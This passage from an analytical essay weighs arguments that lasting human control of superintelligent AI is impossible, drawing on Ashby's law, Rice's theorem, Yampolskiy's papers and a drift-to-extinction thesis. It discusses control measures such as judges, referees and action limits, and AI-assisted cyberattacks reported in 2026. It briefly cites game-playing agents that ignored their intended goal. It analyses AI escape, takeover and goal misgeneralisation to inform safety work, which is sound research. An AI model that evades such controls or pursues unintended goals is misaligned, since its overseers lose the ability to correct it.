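Together, these measures give a firm a reasonable place to stop, at least against attackers who want money, which is the point where an attack would cost more than it could bring in. Singhal is right that the owner chooses this point and that it isn't permanent. Attacks get cheaper, so a defence that is good enough now may not be in a few months.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen since September 2026 (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). The agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers' tools were faster, cheaper and more persistent than human attackers without them, and could find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface in minutes. The agency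 said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

This is decent evidence that imperfect defences still offer protection. The attackers could have looked for obscure weaknesses but mostly used familiar ones that were easy to exploit, so organisations that had dealt with those were much better protected. The evidence doesn't show that good practice would stop a determined opponent with a particular target. The agency could also count only attacks that somebody had noticed. It described the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, and warned that later ones might be quieter.

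The situation may already be changing. On 1 December the NCSC published a second post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, although nobody had planted a flaw in it. The agency now wants organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours. Until they install an update, the bug it fixes is as useful to an attacker as one that nobody has found.

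## Arguments that lasting control is impossible

People can install a security update, park a taxi or cancel a payment only while they are still able to intervene. Several writers argue that people can't keep this ability indefinitely with AI systems much more capable than themselves. Some of their arguments start from theorems, and the dispute is then about whether the conclusion about AI follows.

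### Counting disturbances and responses

In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things), published the law of requisite variety. It concerns a regulator that detects each disturbance and selects a response. In a simple version, Ashby assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. A regulator with two responses can then steer at most two disturbances to the same outcome, so eight disturbances produce at least 8/2 = 4 different outcomes.

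Suppose there are eight kinds of night, which would leave an unheated greenhouse at 11, 12 and so on up to 18 °C. The heater can only be off or add 4 °C. If the grower switches it on for the four coldest kinds of night, the greenhouse is always at 15, 16, 17 or 18 °C. No plan leaves fewer than four possible temperatures.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, gives a more general form:

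V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

Here V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses, measured in bits (the base-2 logarithm of their number). K is the variety that passive protection, such as thicker glass, removes. For the greenhouse, the lower limit on V(E) is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. If thicker glass reduced the eight kinds of night to four, K would be 1 bit and the limit would fall to two outcomes.

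Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. To hold a system's effects to the outcomes they want, people need enough different responses to the different things it does.
2. A superintelligent system could do far more different things than people could respond to.
3. So people couldn't hold its effects to the outcomes they want.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) also cites a theorem by Conant and Ashby, which states that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one.

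But the law is only about the number of outcomes, and several of them may be acceptable. A grower whose tomatoes do well between 15 and 18 °C has enough control with two responses to eight disturbances. Triarchy Press' *The Law of Requisite Variety* quotes Rosalind Armson distinguishing possible outcomes from acceptable ones. Armson then concludes that a system needs a greater variety of responses than of disturbances, which is too strong, because the grower needs fewer.

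Ashby's assumption can also fail, because some responses lead to the same outcome whatever the disturbance. A taxi that pulls into a parking bay ends up stationary whether the trouble was a burst tyre, a dead camera or fog. And Conant and Ashby's theorem describes an ideal regulator, while people usually need only an adequate one. Ashby pointed out that a regulator that reacts to errors can never be perfect, because without errors it would get no information. A thermostat lets a room cool slightly before it switches the heating on, but the room stays comfortable.

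The law still sets a limit. If one night would leave the greenhouse at 10 °C, neither response saves the tomatoes, and a hostile superintelligence would look for disturbances that no available response can counter. The two remedies are to add responses and to reduce V(D) by limiting what the system can do.

### No general test for harm

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, as long as the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

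The theorem applies even to simple properties. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of whether a program adds 1 to any number it receives. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies the theorem to whether an AI agent stays within its refund limit. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) explains that the theorem requires the programs to be written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation. Python and the other general-purpose languages used to write agents are Turing-complete.

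Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use the halting problem to prove that nobody can write a general test for harm:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could decide, for every program and input, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the world, and then does something harmful if T stops.
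3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.
5. So Harm can't exist.

They conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible too. But they call a machine containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A strategy that blocked every harmful action and a few harmless ones would not meet this definition, although most people would gladly accept it.

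The proof also concerns all programs at once. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting AI systems, point out that a similar proof shows no general method can decide whether a program behaves like a calculator. People still build reliable calculators because they write programs whose behaviour they can work out, rather than picking programs at random and testing them.

Particular cases of a problem can be solved even when no method solves every case, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples has since shown. The example is a puzzle about which very small programs write the most symbols before stopping, which is undecidable in general. In 2016 about 40 programs of one size looked as if they would run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that they all do.

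Similarly, nobody can always tell from an arbitrary agent's code whether the agent will respect a refund limit. But the shop's payment software can refuse any refund above $100, whatever the agent's code. People can also prove properties of particular programs within a model of the computer, as Claude did for the compiled libraries.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restrictions like these would suit a superintelligence, because it would need a Turing-complete language and information about the whole world to help with epidemics or climate change. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that, strictly speaking, people can show safety only for systems that can't run every possible program. That goes too far. Payment software can stop even an agent that can run any program from issuing a $101 refund, though defining harm is again the harder problem.

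Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) give the most developed reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept the theorem and propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties. In their simplest design, a "judge" program checks each output of a model and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This works for any model that is certain to stop, because the judge then always has an output to check.

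But an agent runs a model repeatedly, and a judge that examines one output at a time might approve a thousand refunds of $99. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the whole agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. This makes it possible, in principle, to check whether the agent is aligned, but they acknowledge that it doesn't make the agent aligned. They say the main practical difficulty is defining what the judge should approve.

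### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita answers Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). Checking one fixed, finite machine is possible in principle, though it may take impractically long. But no algorithm can certify a property for all possible finite machines, and a system that modifies itself might turn into one that nobody has checked.

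Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, treated as a rule that turns each program into its next version. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version will be safe if the present one is. The paper concludes that a lasting certificate of safety is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

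The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem applies only if Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A rule that installs a new version only with a proof that it is safe never does this, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A system can also keep changing and be obviously harmless. For example, if the nth version of a program prints the number n and does nothing else, no version will print a negative number. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the result doesn't show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

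The paper also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general and so needs its own supervisor. But checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A small proof checker can check proofs that only a very capable model could have written. Nobody has an equivalent checker for business plans or medical advice, though, so the need for a supervisor for every supervisor is a serious worry there.

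Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also prove that full control of AI agents is impossible, in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They propose relying on a variety of agents with different aims that keep one another in check. In their experiments, language models debated ten ethical topics while contrarian agents tried to change the models' opinions. Open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones, which the researchers take as a sign of a more resilient mix. But the experiments measured opinions, not harm, and a model that a contrarian can easily sway may also be easier for an attacker to subvert.

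### Predicting a more intelligent system

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict some systems, but Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a reason that has nothing to do with chaos:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
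4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.
5. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The third step is doubtful. Even a poor chess player can find out a chess program's next move by running a second copy of it on the same position, as long as the program doesn't choose at random. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that the copy does the predicting, but the person still knows the move in advance.

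Even if the proof is sound, it shows only that nobody can predict every decision. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make, but did know that it would try to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* makes a similar point about the world champion Garry Kasparov. A weak player would guess the same move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, but can still expect Kasparov to win. A commenter on *seq rerun belief in intelligence* objected that the same is true of coin tosses, since nobody can predict a single toss but about half of many tosses will be heads. If anything, the objection helps the case against Yampolskiy, because it shows that we can often know the result of a process without knowing its steps.

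Predicting who will win is reassuring only if the winner's aims match ours. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that we can't simply assume we know a learned system's aims, and the game-playing agents that ignored the coin support this. Finding out a learned system's aims is part of the problem of predicting its behavior, so it can't be used to get around that problem.

A better reply is to restrict the actions available to the system. If a chess program can only send its moves to a referee program that rejects illegal ones, we can know that it will never move a rook diagonally without understanding its strategy. This is true however intelligent the program is, as long as the referee has no bugs and the program can't affect the world any other way. Alfonseca and colleagues list restrictions on a system's sensors and actuators, the parts through which it perceives and acts, among the control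 methods that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described.

These restrictions make a system less useful, since one that can only move chess pieces can't help with an epidemic. They are also weakest for a system that gives advice. A list of permitted words would be little protection against a persuasive argument, because the people who read the argument can do things the system can't.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a more general argument, which they regard as less rigorous:

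1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were an algorithm that predicted whether a sufficiently intelligent system would act safely, the system could run it on itself and so predict those results.
3. So there is no such algorithm.

They say they have no argument from first principles for the first premise and rely on its intuitive plausibility. The premise is plausible for the exact decision, but a safety prediction can be much less specific. An agent with $500 and no way to borrow can know, before thinking about what to buy, that it won't spend $501.

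### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's broader argument is about control. *On Controllability of AI* defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". It distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!":

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
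| Explicit | stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder |
| Aligned | drives to a rest stop, guessing that the passenger needs a toilet |
| Delegated | doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because exercise would do the passenger good |

Yampolskiy argues that no kind of control guarantees both safety and control. Yampolskiy's argument against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" An AI that obeys this order is disobeying, and one that disobeys it is doing what the order says, so either way it isn't under explicit control. This shows that no machine can obey every possible order. But an AI that fails to obey a contradictory order isn't necessarily out of control in a dangerous way. A taxi, for example, could respond to such an order by parking.

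Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by saying that a superintelligent adviser's values would have to differ from ours, because an adviser with the same values wouldn't be very useful. This is unconvincing, because a doctor can share a patient's wish to get well and still be useful by knowing more medicine. Yampolskiy sees the other two kinds of control as compromises between the two extremes that guarantee neither safety nor control.

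Yampolskiy's argument depends heavily on demanding certainty. He accepts that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and that people can aim for "Safer AI", but holds that partial safety isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. High stakes do justify a strict standard. But no technology is completely certain to be safe, and if certainty is the standard, a one in ten chance of extinction and a one in a billion chance both fail it. The difference between those risks matters more than almost anything else in deciding what to do.

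### A drift that nobody intends

Remmelt Ellen, Forrest Landry and Will Petillo argue that even an AI system with good aims would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people. They belong to a small group that studies limits to control. The announcement of the group's *Limits to Control Workshop*, planned for June 2025 at the University of Louisville, lists Yampolskiy among the participants and includes a talk by Anders Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

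Their definitions are unusual. One system controls another if it can influence the other to bring about the first system's goal states. To do this, it has to repeatedly sense what is happening, model it, simulate the effects, compare them with its goals and correct the difference. "Safe" means only that the system's effects leave the world within the range of conditions that people need to survive. Ellen asks for a guaranteed upper limit on the chance of human extinction over decades to centuries. Ellen uses "general AI" to mean machinery that learns, maintains itself and makes its own parts without human help. No present AI system fits this description, because people run the mines, chip factories and power stations.

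The argument then goes:

1. Such machinery has effects on the world, and on itself, that are too numerous and complex for any control mechanism to track and correct.
2. Its parts vary as they learn, and those whose effects help them to last and multiply become more common.
3. Artificial parts can work in a far wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can survive, and they don't need oxygen.
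4. So the machinery gradually changes the planet to suit itself, and the conditions eventually kill everyone.

The machinery doesn't have to want this, because the process resembles natural selection. Landry estimates that it would take less than 500 years. Petillo considers the objection that the same reasoning would doom humanity even without AI, since people also change their environment in ways they don't foresee. Petillo answers that people depend on the living world, and this pushes them back to looking after it, while self-sufficient machinery would not depend on it.

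Petillo says the premise critics mostly reject is the first, that the control needed always exceeds the control any system could have. Petillo's examples show why this isn't absurd. Aircraft engineers are good at preventing crashes, but nobody controls all of aviation's effects on society. The plough helped bring about dense populations, ruling elites and large-scale war, which its inventors could hardly have predicted.

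To keep people alive, though, a controller only has to keep a limited number of conditions within bounds, such as the temperature and the oxygen in the air. As in the reply to Ashby's law, it doesn't have to track every effect, and a thermostat doesn't track individual air molecules. A slow fall in oxygen would be easy to measure long before it was dangerous, but acting on the measurement might be much harder if the machinery causing the fall had become too powerful to stop.

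Selection can also lose. Suppose a harmful variant of some component would spread by 10% in each generation, but the control system removes a share c of the copies. The number of copies is then multiplied by

1.1 × (1 − c)

in each generation. If c is 20%, this is 0.88 and the variant dies out. If c is 5%, it is about 1.05 and the variant spreads. The pressure to spread is the same in both cases, so the existence of such pressure doesn't settle the outcome.

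Supporters can answer that c won't stay constant. Variants that escape detection survive, so the control system may lose its effect, much as antibiotics do. Digital machinery has an advantage over bacteria here because it can copy code almost perfectly. A random copying error has about 1 chance in 10⁷⁷ of getting past a 256-bit check. Such a check doesn't prevent changes the system makes by learning, or pollution from its factories, which are closer to what Landry and Ellen have in mind.

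One critic told Ellen that a capable AI with the right aims would foresee the drift and design its successors to prevent it. Ellen replied that this assumes the ability in dispute, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever says the system would be safe. Ellen is right that the critic hadn't shown that such a design is possible, but the group hasn't shown that it is impossible either. The word "necessarily" is also strong, because nobody has measured either side of the inequality it describes.

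### From some risk each year to certain failure

Arguments of this kind often rely on time, as Perrow's argument about accidents does. If there is some chance each year of losing control for good, it seems that people must lose it eventually. Let pₜ be the chance of failure in year t, given that there has been none before. The chance of getting through n years is

S = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

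If the risk of losing control stays at 1% a year, the probability of keeping control approaches zero over time. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, that probability never falls below about 98%, even though some risk remains every year.

As long as no single year makes failure certain, the chance of never failing is above zero if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the total is 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which never exceeds 2%. But if the risk declines more slowly, from 1% in the first year to a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and failure is eventually certain.

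| Yearly risk | Chance of no failure in a century | Chance of no failure ever |
|---|---|---|
| always 1% | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every year | 98% | 98% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 0 |

In the last case, the chance of failure takes about 10³⁰ years to reach one half, and the Sun will be gone long before then. So even a valid proof of eventual failure could be irrelevant in practice, depending on how large the yearly risk is and how fast it falls.

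The dispute is therefore over whether people can make the risk fall fast enough. It might fall if engineers learn from near misses, or if AI systems help design better safeguards. But it might rise if each year brings more capable systems and more copies of them. An annual risk of 0.1% that doubles every year passes 50% in the tenth year, and the chance of getting through all ten years without a failure is about 28%.

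By the 3/n rule, a century without a failure shows only that a constant yearly risk is probably below about 3%, not that the risk is falling. Anyone who claims that the risk is halving has to identify a cause, such as a change in how people build the systems or in what they allow the systems to do.

### Whether to build such systems

The arguments differ in how much their proponents have proved and in what the arguments imply for someone deciding whether to build a very capable system.

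| Argument | Status | What it implies for building |
|---|---|---|
| Requisite variety | theorem, under Ashby's assumptions | give people more responses, or the system fewer possible actions |
| No general test for harm | theorem about all programs | don't build an arbitrary system and expect to verify it afterwards |
| Lasting certificates for self-modifying systems | theorem for some rules of self-modification; the wider claim is a conjecture | allow changes only under rules that preserve safety |
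| Unpredictable decisions | follows from a definition, if predicting a decision takes as much intelligence as making it | don't rely on foreseeing each action |
| Uncontrollability | conjecture, apart from the paradox about orders | if true, don't build a superintelligence |
| Drift towards lethal conditions | conjecture | if true, never build self-sufficient machinery |

The conjectures could still be true. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, has pointed out that someone who calls safe AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has proved the problem solvable either, and that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in a solution. Engineers in other fields often build things without such a proof, but they can usually survive a failed attempt. The alignment researcher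 Paul Christiano has noted that a proof of impossibility would be useful, because nobody wants to build a system with the wrong aims and the proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to.

Someone who gives the drift argument only a small chance of being right still has a reason for caution, because the loss would be irreversible. The argument applies only to machinery that can do without people, so a cautious person could oppose fully automating the mines, chip factories and power stations that AI systems depend on, and still use AI for much else.
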